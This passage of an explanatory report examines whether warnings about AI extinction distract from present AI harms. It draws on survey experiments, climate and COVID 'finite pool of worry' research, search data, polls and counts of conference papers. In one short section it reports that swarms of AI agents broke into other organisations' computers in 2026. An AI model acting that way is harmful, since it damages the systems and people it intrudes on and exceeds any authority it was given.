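Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely and how damaging they thought AI harms were, which is not quite the same as asking how concerned they were. A person can rate biased hiring software as just as likely and damaging as before, and still care about it less because she is now thinking about extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz raised a similar doubt in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* about another of their findings, that people are more concerned about present harms than about existential ones. Participants rated present harms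 as more likely, but they rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

People rating risks also don't have to choose between them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, suggests that this can matter. Experts rated the severity of the risks they knew best, and then everybody picked three top concerns from a list of 24. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came 20th by severity but eighth among the top concerns. Part of the gap may come from different people answering the two questions. Still, a harm whose rating holds steady may not keep its place on a short list. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank the risks in their first two studies, and invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on the ratings.

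### How others received the result

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI, responded that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the paper was not what persuaded him. In his comment, reproduced in Mowshowitz's post, he distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi had tested, from distraction among the coalitions of advocates that influence policy. He thought the coalitions had not been distracted either, but he based this on his own observation of politics since 2023.

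A reader of the same post pointed out that the finding covers only the effect of existential headlines on concern about present harms. Talk of present harms might still reduce concern about extinction, as some people in AI safety complain. Some participants read only about present harms, so the experiments could test this, but the article reports effect sizes only for the existential headlines.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication. Later writers who cite the result mostly limit its scope. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, cites it as evidence against "a simple individual-level distraction hypothesis" but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also discusses work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential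 governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### Whether worry runs out or spreads

Psychologists have two competing hypotheses about how worry about one threat affects worry about others. According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. According to the affect generalisation hypothesis, worrying about one threat makes people more worried in general.

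The experimental evidence for a finite pool was thin for a long time. Ekinci and Van Lange (2023), in *Lost in between crises*, knew of one earlier experiment that had tested it, from 2004, with 14 farmers. Some of the farmers saw a forecast of a very dry spring and the rest saw information about past seasons. Those who saw the forecast worried more about the climate and less about other risks, such as political uncertainty. With so few people, one or two unusually anxious farmers could have produced that result. (Other researchers have looked for the pool in polls and search records, where nobody assigns the threat at random.)

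Affect generalisation goes back to a 1983 study by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, in which people who had read about one cause of death also judged unrelated dangers to be greater. A sad story that mentioned no risk had almost the same effect, so the cause seems to have been the readers' mood rather than anything they had learned about danger.

Ekinci and Van Lange tested the two hypotheses against each other in May 2021, in two experiments with 402 and 400 people in Britain. Half the participants read a gloomy text about the future of the COVID-19 pandemic and wrote down what worried them most about it. The other half read about the history of doors and wrote about what they would look for when buying one. The first experiment then measured willingness to act on climate change, and the second measured willingness to help refugees. Participants said what they intended to do and how much of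 a possible £10 bonus they would give to a relevant charity. Three people in each experiment received the bonus, and the researchers donated the amounts those people had pledged.

The pandemic text made people more anxious. Its readers averaged 47 on an anxiety scale from 0 to 100 in both experiments, against 36 and 32 for those who had read about doors. But the extra anxiety had no clear effect on what people did about the other crises. Readers of the pandemic text offered 5 pence more to the climate charity (95% confidence interval from 56 pence less to 65 pence more) and 21 pence more to the refugee charity (from 45 pence less to 87 pence more). Their stated intentions didn't differ reliably from the other group's either. The results support neither hypothesis, though the intervals are wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction.

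One measure made participants choose between topics by asking them to pick two they would like to read about from a list of six: COVID-19, climate change, refugees, fashion, sport and online programmes. In the first experiment, the pandemic text raised the odds of picking COVID-19 by about half, but Ekinci and Van Lange found no matching loss of interest in climate change or refugees. The extra picks could have come from the other three topics, just as researchers moved from "other topics" in one row of the hypothetical field of 100. The second experiment did not repeat the increase.

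People who felt closer to the pandemic, for example because they or someone close to them had been affected, gave more to both charities, which is a hint of affect generalisation. But Ekinci and Van Lange had not assigned anyone to feel close to it, and people who did may differ from others in many ways. The researchers also suggest that both hypotheses might be true and cancel out, or that the anxiety faded too quickly to matter. By May 2021, the control group, who read about doors, had been living with COVID-19 for over a year, so the study compared more exposure to the threat with slightly less. Hoes and Gilardi's control group had likewise had a year of news about extinction from AI before the first study began.

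Affect generalisation could explain why the existential headlines raised the first study's ratings of present harms, but so could ordinary reasoning. Someone who learns that AI might one day escape human control may infer that it is powerful enough to do lesser damage now. Learning about a virus gives people little reason to make a similar inference about a refugee crisis, so the COVID-19 experiments are a poor guide to how strongly concern might spread between AI risks.

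### Solar geoengineering and carbon offsets

Some climate scientists study stratospheric aerosol injection, which would cool the planet by releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Critics fear that people who hear about it will feel less need to cut emissions, an effect known as moral hazard or risk compensation. This version of the distraction argument resembles the complaint about reusable bottles, which also holds that one response to a problem weakens another.

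Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, tested this with real money. Members of a German online panel first read a text on climate change. One group also read about aerosol injection, including its risks and benefits, and another read more about future climate change, to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of a longer text. Participants could then spend €10 provided by the researchers on carbon offsets, payments that cut emissions elsewhere, at €1 for 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and keep whatever they did not spend.

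People who read only the basic text bought 4.00 offsets on average, those who read the longer climate text bought 4.22, and those who read about aerosol injection bought 4.59. These differences are not statistically significant. After adjusting for education, moral attitudes and other characteristics, Merk and colleagues estimated that the aerosol text increased purchases by a statistically significant 0.77 offsets. They explain the increase by saying that people saw the technology as a threat and wanted to make it unnecessary. But people who accepted laboratory research on it also bought more, which fits this explanation less well.

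The evidence for an increase is weaker than the evidence against a decrease. The researchers adjusted for several characteristics that they asked about only after people had read the texts, and in some cases after the purchase. If the texts changed those answers, the adjustment could create or hide a difference. They also excluded 604 of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly for taking less than 12 minutes or for answering "don't know" to an important question. The 12-minute limit was the same for everyone, although one group had less to read. If the exclusions depended on what people read, the remaining groups may not be comparable, despite random assignment. If the exclusions didn't bias the result, the unadjusted averages imply an effect somewhere between −0.1 and +1.3 offsets, so a large reduction is unlikely.

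Later experiments on geoengineering have mostly found no effect in either direction. Merk and Wagner (2024), in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, showed messages to about 340,000 people on Facebook and measured whether they then supported an environmental charity. Messages that mentioned geoengineering differed little in effect from ordinary climate messages, except when the messenger or the framing was extreme. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, found no significant effect on support for cutting emissions among 2,284 Americans, whether they measured it by behaviour or by stated preference. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, found the same for average support.

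Calm, balanced information about geoengineering doesn't seem to weaken support for cutting emissions. The exception in the Facebook experiment matters for AI because warnings about extinction are seldom calm and often come from people who run AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi reduced such differences by putting every headline in the same newspaper style.

### What one reading can and cannot show

Together, these experiments make it hard to believe that a warning about one threat immediately crowds out an ordinary reader's concern about others. Tests on thousands of people should have detected such an effect more than once. Versions of the distraction argument about journalists, researchers and funders mostly depend on mechanisms that survey experiments don't test.

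Hoes and Gilardi gave people extinction stories without taking any others away, whereas an extinction story on a front page displaces another, perhaps one about wrongful arrests. They then asked directly about present harms, which drew attention back to those harms. In ordinary life, nobody may ask. The experiments therefore test whether people discount a harm when prompted to think about it, but not whether they stop thinking about it without a prompt.

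The participants also answered alone, so they couldn't copy one another's focus, as people do in the Noema account of distraction. We also can't infer the effect of years of headlines from the effect of five, because repetition could weaken or strengthen it.

Averages can also miss changes in the few people who matter most to a field. Suppose a warning about extinction persuades one reader in a thousand to leave fairness research or redirect a large donation. That is about one person in a study of 1,200, which would barely change the average, but a small field could lose a good part of its staff or budget if its members or donors were among those persuaded. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post similarly suggested that the result may hold for people with a passing interest in AI, while those committed to one camp dismiss the other's concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work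 mainly for advocacy and policy organisations, argue that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilised the general public, and that nearer harms such as lost jobs raise more concern. If they are right, extinction warnings affect the general public less than other audiences, so the public is a poor group in which to test for displacement.

People who allocate funding and set research agendas might react differently from survey participants. In a 2019 survey, Merk and other researchers found signs of moral hazard over geoengineering among lay people but not among experts, so professionals may be harder to distract. They also face choices that survey participants do not, such as which of two grant applications to turn down. Merk and colleagues said their offset experiment left open whether policymakers or interest groups would cut their efforts. Wagner told DeWeerdt (2024), in *Does discussing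 geoengineering derail climate action?*, that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want".

A more direct test of the dispute, which nobody seems to have run, would recruit grant reviewers or legislative staff, brief a random half of them on extinction risk from AI, and have all of them recommend how to spend a real sum of money. They would need the option of leaving some of the money unspent or taking money from subjects other than AI, because if they had to split a fixed sum between two AI problems, more for one would always mean less for the other.

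## Polls, searches and news: how public attention shifts between threats

Researchers can also use polls, search records and social media posts to study how people react to a threat in everyday life. Unlike the experiments, these sources can show whether people stop thinking about a harm when nobody asks them about it, but much else changes at the same time and could explain the result.

Most of this research is about climate change, not AI. In early 2020, COVID-19 dominated the news within weeks, which gave researchers an unusual chance to see how a new threat affects concern about an old one.

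### Two finite pools

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed the finite pool of worry in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. It later seemed to fit the 2008 recession, after which more people doubted that climate change was real or serious. A weaker variant, the finite pool of attention, holds only that people who pay more attention to one threat pay less to others. It leaves open whether they also worry less about those other threats. Someone who hasn't mentioned the climate for a month may still tell a pollster that it worries her as much as ever.

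Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. They found little sign of displacement, unlike earlier studies that had linked the recession to doubts about the climate. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Participants had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19, though for the UK alone the two were almost level.

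The same researchers also had almost 124 million tweets posted from within the UK. From March 2019 to February 2020, 0.145% of them contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020 only 0.064% did, and the highest monthly share during the pandemic (0.085%) was below the lowest of the year before (0.104%). The share could have fallen because people tweeted more about everything else, but the total number of tweets would have had to more than double for the number of climate tweets to stay the same.

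The comparison has no control group, and 2019 was an unusual year, with school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and a British law committing the country to net-zero emissions. Evensen and colleagues acknowledge that these events might have raised concern by as much as the pandemic lowered it. They doubt this because only about 3% of the sample had taken part in the strikes or protests or had a relative who did, and people who had heard about such events had not changed their views any differently from people who hadn't. Some of the fall in the Twitter figures may also be the end of a 2019 peak that would have passed without the pandemic.

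Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since the recession. If so, people may keep worrying about a threat they have known about for decades when they would stop worrying about a newer one, such as biased hiring software.

### Related and unrelated threats

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tested both hypotheses in the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 spread, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, an earlier presentation of the project, lists the data as about 15,000 survey responses from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, another 5,000 from a representative American sample, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

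The regression tables that accompany the preprint *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* show how people's answers in the six cities changed with the number of new cases. Each figure below is the change in the average answer when the logarithm of daily cases rises by one (nearly a tripling of cases, if the logarithm is natural). Figures marked "n.s." are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

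| Subject | Worry about it | Thinking about it | Discussing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Jobs | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Climate change | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.004 (n.s.) |
| Terrorism | +0.001 (n.s.) | −0.02 | −0.01 (n.s.) |

The effects on thinking about climate change are tiny. Even a thousandfold rise in cases would lower the score by no more than about 0.1 points. Tweets about the climate fell far more steeply, so people may have kept thinking about it while posting about something else.

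The tables also complicate the finding on worry. Worry about climate change fell gradually over those eight months, by at least 0.1 points, and in the model this decline is an effect of time, not of case numbers. Since the pandemic progressed over the same months, some of that effect may have been due to the pandemic. However, Sisco and colleagues also found that when the same person became more worried about COVID-19, their worry about the climate tended to rise too. This is better evidence than a comparison between people, because some people worry about everything.

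The rows for the economy and jobs matter more for AI. Worry and attention both rose for these topics. In the tweets and news articles, too, more coverage of COVID-19 went along with more coverage of the economy and unemployment and less of climate change and terrorism. Other news had similarly increased attention to the recession in Zhu's study. When a new problem appears, people seem to pay more attention to problems they connect with it and less to those they don't.

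The risk of extinction from AI and bias in software involve the same technology, but they are less closely linked than the pandemic and unemployment were. Lockdowns put people out of work, so anyone following the pandemic had to follow unemployment too. But a reader can follow a debate about superintelligence for months without reading about a wrongful arrest involving biased software.

### Why researchers read the tweets differently

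Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, reached the opposite conclusion from Evensen and Sisco. On days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets contained less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh took both results as support for the finite pool of worry.

The researchers also had tweet counts, which help show whether attention fell in absolute terms, not only as a share. According to their university's account, *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* (2022), tweets mentioning "climate change" fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. That is a drop of about a third, even though Twitter had more active users in 2021 and the traditional media covered the climate more.

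However, both hypotheses predict a fall in the number of tweets, so a fall can't distinguish between them. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Smirnov and Hsieh describe the finite pool of worry as a tendency to avoid dealing with several bad events at once, and conclude that the pandemic redirects "public attention". Sisco and colleagues would call that a finite pool of attention.

Only the finite pool of worry predicts the fall in fear and anger, but a change in who was tweeting could also explain it. Suppose that of 100 tweets about the climate, alarmed members of the public write 60, half of them fearful, and news outlets and campaign groups write 40, of which 4 are fearful. Then 34% of the tweets are fearful. If the pandemic halves the public's tweets to 30, of which 15 are fearful, and the organisations tweet as before, 19 of the 70 tweets are fearful, or 27%, even though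 nobody has become less afraid.

The surveys avoid this problem by asking every participant about climate change, and Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same people again. But the questions themselves remind people of climate change, just as the questions in the AI experiments reminded people of present harms. The tweets show what comes to mind unprompted, so they are better evidence of attention, while the surveys are better evidence of worry.

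A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), covered nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022 and again found less fear and anxiety in climate tweets when COVID-19 surged. It used three word lists to measure emotion and allowed for media coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 election. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years as people got used to the virus. The abstract acknowledges that survey research favours the finite pool of attention.

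Facebook users behaved much like Twitter users. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) analysed every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80% in the spring of 2020, recovered briefly during the record wildfires and droughts of that autumn, then fell again. The brief recovery suggests that events could still draw people's attention to the climate during the pandemic.

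People's capacity for worry may still be limited. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, describes the evidence on this as mixed and cites work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

### Searches for AI harms in 2023

In December 2023, Erich Grunewald made what seems to have been the first attempt to test the distraction argument about AI with data. Grunewald worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the people concerned about existential risk than to their critics. He looked at five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants to their organisations, and a comparison with environmentalism.

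The searches were the most elaborate part. Grunewald wanted to know whether interest in existential risk changed interest in 14 other topics, which included present harms as well as ethics researchers and organisations. The difficulty is that a big AI story can raise all of these together. He therefore used a causal model in which general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in the other topic. In its simplest form it looks like this:

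Y = b·X + c·A + e

Y is search interest in a topic such as copyright, X is interest in existential risk, A is interest in AI generally, and e is everything else that affects Y. He wanted to find b, the change in Y, in standard deviations, when X rises by one standard deviation and A stays the same. A negative b would mean that existential risk draws interest away from the topic.

The table gives some of his estimates, with 95% intervals, based on searches since January 2022. The last column shows how interest in each topic changed between the months before existential risk became big news in spring 2023 and the months after.

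| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to +0.39) | +0.5 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 (−0.24 to +0.13) | +0.3 |
| Meredith Whittaker | +0.1 (−0.06 to +0.35) | +0.6 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (+0.06 to +0.49) | +0.3 |
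| Emily Bender | +0.4 (+0.20 to +0.59) | −0.1 |

For ten of the 14 topics, the interval includes zero. Of the other four, two gained searches and two lost them. Copyright was the only present harm that Grunewald said might have lost searches, and he thought the result uninformative because people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. But the interval for "AI ethics" is also below zero, and his objection doesn't apply to that term. The effect is small, and with 14 topics one such result could easily be chance.

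Interest in copyright grew more than interest in any other topic, but the model implies that it would have grown even more without the talk of extinction. Interest in Bender, by contrast, would have been lower without that talk, according to the model.

How much this means depends on the model's assumption about e, which is that the other causes of interest in existential risk are unrelated to the other causes of interest in the topic. That assumption probably didn't hold in 2023. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to warn about the dangers of AI. Someone who read about it might have searched for existential risk and also for Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired. In the model, it would then look as if interest in existential risk had raised interest in Gebru, when one story about Google had caused both. Grunewald conceded that there were probably confounding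 factors like this and called the evidence weak.

As a check, Grunewald tested whether interest in existential risk raised searches for well-known safety figures, as it surely should have. Searches rose for four of the five, but only slightly: by 0.3 standard deviations for the computer scientist Stuart Russell and 0.1 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called in *Time* that March for AI development to be shut down. Grunewald found this reassuring, but it could equally mean that the method misses most of an effect even where one obviously exists. In that case, the near-zero estimates for ethics researchers are weaker evidence than they seem.

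Most of Grunewald's other evidence also suggested that concern about existential risk had not crowded out AI ethics. Ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan. Foundations made new grants to AI ethics groups that year. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs alongside the larger dangers. The main exception was the British AI Safety Summit in November, where three of the four round tables on risks concerned matters close to existential risk. Grunewald considered this weak evidence of crowding out, because the organizers of an international meeting have reason to choose problems that no country can handle alone.

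Grunewald doubted the distraction argument, but he also questioned a comparison with environmentalism that others use against it. They sometimes say that nobody accuses warnings of climate catastrophe of distracting from overfishing or habitat loss. (The plastic dispute shows that some scientists do make such complaints.) Grunewald thought these complaints were rare because few environmentalists care only about the near term, whereas many people in AI reject the speculative risks altogether. Rich countries took up climate change after they had reduced air pollution, but he noted that air could have become cleaner even if climate change had been a distraction.

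This evidence covers the first few months after the open letters. Nobody seems to have repeated the search analysis with later data, and Grunewald's topics don't include jobs, schools or data centres, which critics now say people neglect.

### High concern, low salience

In more recent US polling, Saad (2026), *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Worry about this everyday harm rose while warnings of extinction were also in the news, which does not support the idea of a finite pool of worry. However, AI also improved a good deal over that year, which could have raised the figure by itself.

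The answers look very different when pollsters don't mention technology. In July 2026 Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 American adults to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Under half a percent, or fewer than six people, gave answers that Gallup classed as "advancement of computers/technology". The figure was that low in every month from January to July except April, when it reached 1%. Two later readings in Gallup's trend table are also 1%. If Gallup kept to its monthly schedule, these are from August and September, and only the second could reflect any reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Before the midterm elections, voters gave priority to the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

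Narayanan built on this contrast in October 2026 with his co-author Sayash Kapoor. The two argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will resemble those of the industrial revolution. They wrote that people are very concerned about AI but that it has low salience, and that people who work in AI badly overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it. They put the share of people who name AI or technology as the top problem at about half a percent, which matches Gallup's tables for the first half of the year but is slightly below the latest readings.

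The Gallup category is a rough measure of interest in AI. Someone who fears that a chatbot will take their job may answer "unemployment", which Gallup counts under the economy. The category also covers all kinds of technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most people counted in it are thinking of something like a local data centre. A rise from 0.5% to 1% represents only half a dozen more respondents.

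Low salience weakens one version of the distraction argument. If about one American in a hundred names technology of any kind as the top problem, almost no one in this poll could switch from algorithmic bias to extinction. Any large increase in people naming extinction would have to come from those who now name subjects such as immigration or the cost of living. A problem can also get resources despite a low ranking. The environment, including climate change, was also at 1% in July 2026, yet it has a large research field and many laws.

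### The resignation and the hacks

AI stories do compete for space in the news, and Narayanan and Kapoor think editors chose badly among them in 2026. Reports that summer that swarms of AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers got a "smattering of headlines". Coxon's resignation in September, with its warning about extinction, got far more coverage. Narayanan and Kapoor put the difference at "orders of magnitude", which would mean at least a hundredfold, but they gave no count of articles, and nobody else seems to have published one.

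Their explanation for the difference resembles Hilgartner and Bosk's point about drama. Reports of hacking appear every day, and these attacks did no known harm to ordinary people, while extinction is easy to feel strongly about. Narayanan and Kapoor think this warning of extinction was more successful than earlier ones partly because the safety community was already alarmed by the hacks and eager to talk to reporters once there was a story to attach its fears to. The public also learned that many AI executives consider catastrophe fairly likely and are racing ahead anyway.

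Narayanan had already given up the view that extinction warnings distract the groups that influence policy. This complaint is about a different audience. He and Kapoor accept that the warnings are sincere but consider them mistaken and harmful to AI safety. The problems they want people to hear about include some catastrophic ones, such as cyberattacks that cascade across the internet, so they are distinguishing well-grounded risks from speculative ones, whether or not the harm has happened yet.

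Even if Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of the coverage is right, it shows that editors preferred one story to the other, which isn't enough to establish crowding out. The hacks came to light weeks before Coxon resigned and had already failed to become a major story, so the resignation can't have caused that failure. Their other main example, pandemic preparation, has the same problem. At least 11 high-level panels have called for better preparation since the 2009 swine flu, and governments never carried out most of the recommendations. That neglect began long before extinction by AI was in the news.

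The resignation could still have displaced other stories in September, but only a count of articles could establish that. It may also have brought the hacks some late attention. Philip Ball, for example, told readers about the break-in at Hugging Face in his column that month.

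## What AI conferences published on safety and ethics, 2020 to 2025

Research projects take months or years, so a shift in what researchers study should show up later and last longer than a shift in newspaper coverage, which can happen overnight. AI researchers publish much of their work at large annual conferences, where referees choose among the submissions. Counting the accepted papers on each topic gives a rough measure of how researchers spent their time.

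*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) counts the papers on AI safety and AI ethics among the 69,290 that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language technology and three AI ethics. Silva and Oduro argue that the field of AI safety ignores harm to Black people, and they wanted to see whose harm its papers discuss.

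### Sorting the papers

Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. Ethics covered harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Safety covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to prevent misalignment, misuse and loss of control. The third class covered research on the reliability of ordinary models, and the fourth covered everything else. A related model then reread the 8,374 candidates for safety or ethics and kept those in which that concern was at least as important as the paper's other goals. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

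To check the labels, they ran an unrelated model on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether a paper was a candidate and 85% of decisions about whether to keep it. The second figure is inflated because most candidates were kept, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 for the first decision and only 0.46 for the second.

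One of the two researchers also judged 131 cases in which the models gave different labels, and agreed with the original label in 96. The original model did worst at the first sorting, where the researcher agreed with it in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, it had wrongly kept a paper, which is the less serious mistake because the second reading removes many such papers.

The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the errors would have to change from year to year to create a false trend. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers three of the same conferences from 2019 to 2026. In that count, safety's share of accepted papers rose more than 25-fold, with an especially steep rise between 2023 and 2024. Silva and Oduro's count rose most sharply between the same two years, from 160 safety papers to 580.

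### Growth in both fields

The table compares the first and last years of Silva and Oduro's count.

| Subject | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 | Growth | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 times | 4.6% | 6.0% |
| Everything else | 6,594 | 17,665 | 2.7 times | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times | 100% | 100% |

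Safety overtook ethics in 2025, but the number of ethics papers had almost quadrupled by then. Silva and Oduro describe the share of ethics papers as staying between 5% and 7%, though it rose by 1.4 percentage points from 2020 to 2025. The share of safety papers rose by 5.9 points, and both gains came out of the share of papers on neither subject. In the hypothetical field of 100 researchers, the closest case is outsiders joining both groups, except that here the share of ethics rose too.

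Safety papers could increase this fast without a fall in ethics papers because the conferences accepted 13,214 more papers in 2025 than in 2020. Of that increase, 1,248 were safety papers and 895 were ethics papers. The conferences were already expanding before 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. The number of keynote talks and prizes doesn't grow in the same way.

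Growth in ethics papers overall doesn't guarantee growth in the topics that critics worry about. Fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers throughout, so research on it must have grown about as fast as ethics research overall. Papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69. But at two of the largest machine learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers concern privacy, and much of that work is about the mathematics of protecting data. Only 27 papers in six years were mainly about surveillance and policing, and 58 were mainly about labour and data work. In 2023, critics said that talk of extinction was pushing aside the harms in both areas. The small counts show that these harms are neglected, but research on them may have been just as scarce before anyone was talking about extinction.

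### A dip at the technical conferences

The results are less clear if we leave out the three ethics conferences. At the seven conferences on machine learning and language, which published 97% of the safety papers, ethics made up 4.2% of papers in 2025, compared with 6.4% for safety. Silva and Oduro say that ethics "fell" to this level.

Silva and Oduro show the earlier years only as a line on a chart, but other numbers in the paper allow a rough estimate. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 65.8%, or about 2,780, appeared at the technical conferences. Subtracting the 836 from 2025 leaves about 1,945 for the previous five years, or 4.1% of the 47,881 papers those conferences published in that period, so 2025 was an average year for ethics. Silva and Oduro report that the ethics conferences' share of ethics papers declined from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25. This implies that ethics made up roughly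 3% of papers at the technical conferences in 2020–22 and 5% in 2023–24, so the fall in 2025 was from a peak.

The number of ethics papers at these conferences almost certainly rose even in 2025, when it reached 836. Ethics never exceeded about 7% of papers across all ten conferences, so there were at most about 1,020 ethics papers in 2024. About 280 of those would have appeared at the ethics conferences, leaving at most about 740 at the others.

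But safety may still have crowded out ethics despite the rise. That depends on L₀, here the number of ethics papers the technical conferences would have published in 2025 if safety had not taken off. If ethics would have kept its 5% share from 2023–24, L₀ is about 985, and the conferences published about 150 fewer ethics papers than expected. If its share would have returned to the five-year average of 4.1%, L₀ is about 800, and they published slightly more than expected. We can't tell from the counts which baseline is right, and because the percentages are rounded, the loss under the first could be anywhere from a few dozen papers to about 200.

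Even a real loss of work on discrimination might have a cause other than attention to safety. Silva and Oduro mention political attacks on research associated with diversity, equity and inclusion, which could discourage people from submitting papers on discrimination.

### "Overshadowing" and displacement

Silva and Oduro argue that safety has been "overshadowing AI ethics", and that political and monetary influence has shifted the focus from harms that affect people now to existential risk. Their counts support part of this argument. Safety has become the larger field at these conferences, and only 11% of its papers mention harm to people or social groups, even in a single sentence, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities.

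This is partly because their rules class most work on social bias in language models as ethics, so a safety paper about racism is unlikely to count as safety. They acknowledge this and also check the words that papers use, which doesn't depend on the labels. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three describe racial harm as a matter of safety. The others include studies that found harm to speakers of African American English from toxic-language filters and from training meant to make models behave well. Papers tend to present harm from a safety measure as an ethics problem. This fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's complaint that the narrow definition of safety makes it harder to see connected problems together.

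The counts give much less support to the claim that safety shifted research away from racial harm. The number of papers focused on race quadrupled while the conferences roughly tripled in size, and the number naming Black communities rose from 7 to 24. Silva and Oduro had expected race-focused work to remain absent from the conferences where safety was growing, and it mostly did. The four machine learning conferences published only 30 such papers in six years. Since they had so little race-focused work to begin with, the growth of safety can't have displaced much of it, though it may have prevented more from being published there. Silva and Oduro also discuss money and political influence, but they didn't measure either.

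### Language models as a common cause

The number of safety papers jumped in 2024, a year after the open letters about extinction, which is about how long a new interest would take to reach the conferences. The jump also came little more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, when the whole field turned to large language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 5 papers on these models at the main language technology conference in 2022 and 447 in 2025, by which time they far outnumbered papers on older subjects such as machine translation. If fairness researchers did lose colleagues or places in the programme, this boom is at least as likely a cause as fear of extinction.

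The same boom gave bias researchers a great deal to write about. *Whose fairness?* (2026) analyses 692 papers on bias in AI, 53 from 2021 and 145 from 2023, and names language models as one of two subjects that drove the surge. Silva and Oduro counted 1 race-focused paper about generative models in 2020 and about 37 in 2025, more than half of that year's race-focused papers.

So the parallel growth of safety and ethics is also only weak evidence that they are complements. Language models could have driven both, just as general interest in AI could have in Grunewald's analysis of searches.

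### Competition within safety

The distraction argument is about catastrophe, but few of the new safety papers deal with catastrophe directly. Three subjects account for 72% of them in Silva and Oduro's count:

- interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model (761 papers);
- red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422);
- alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers want (398).

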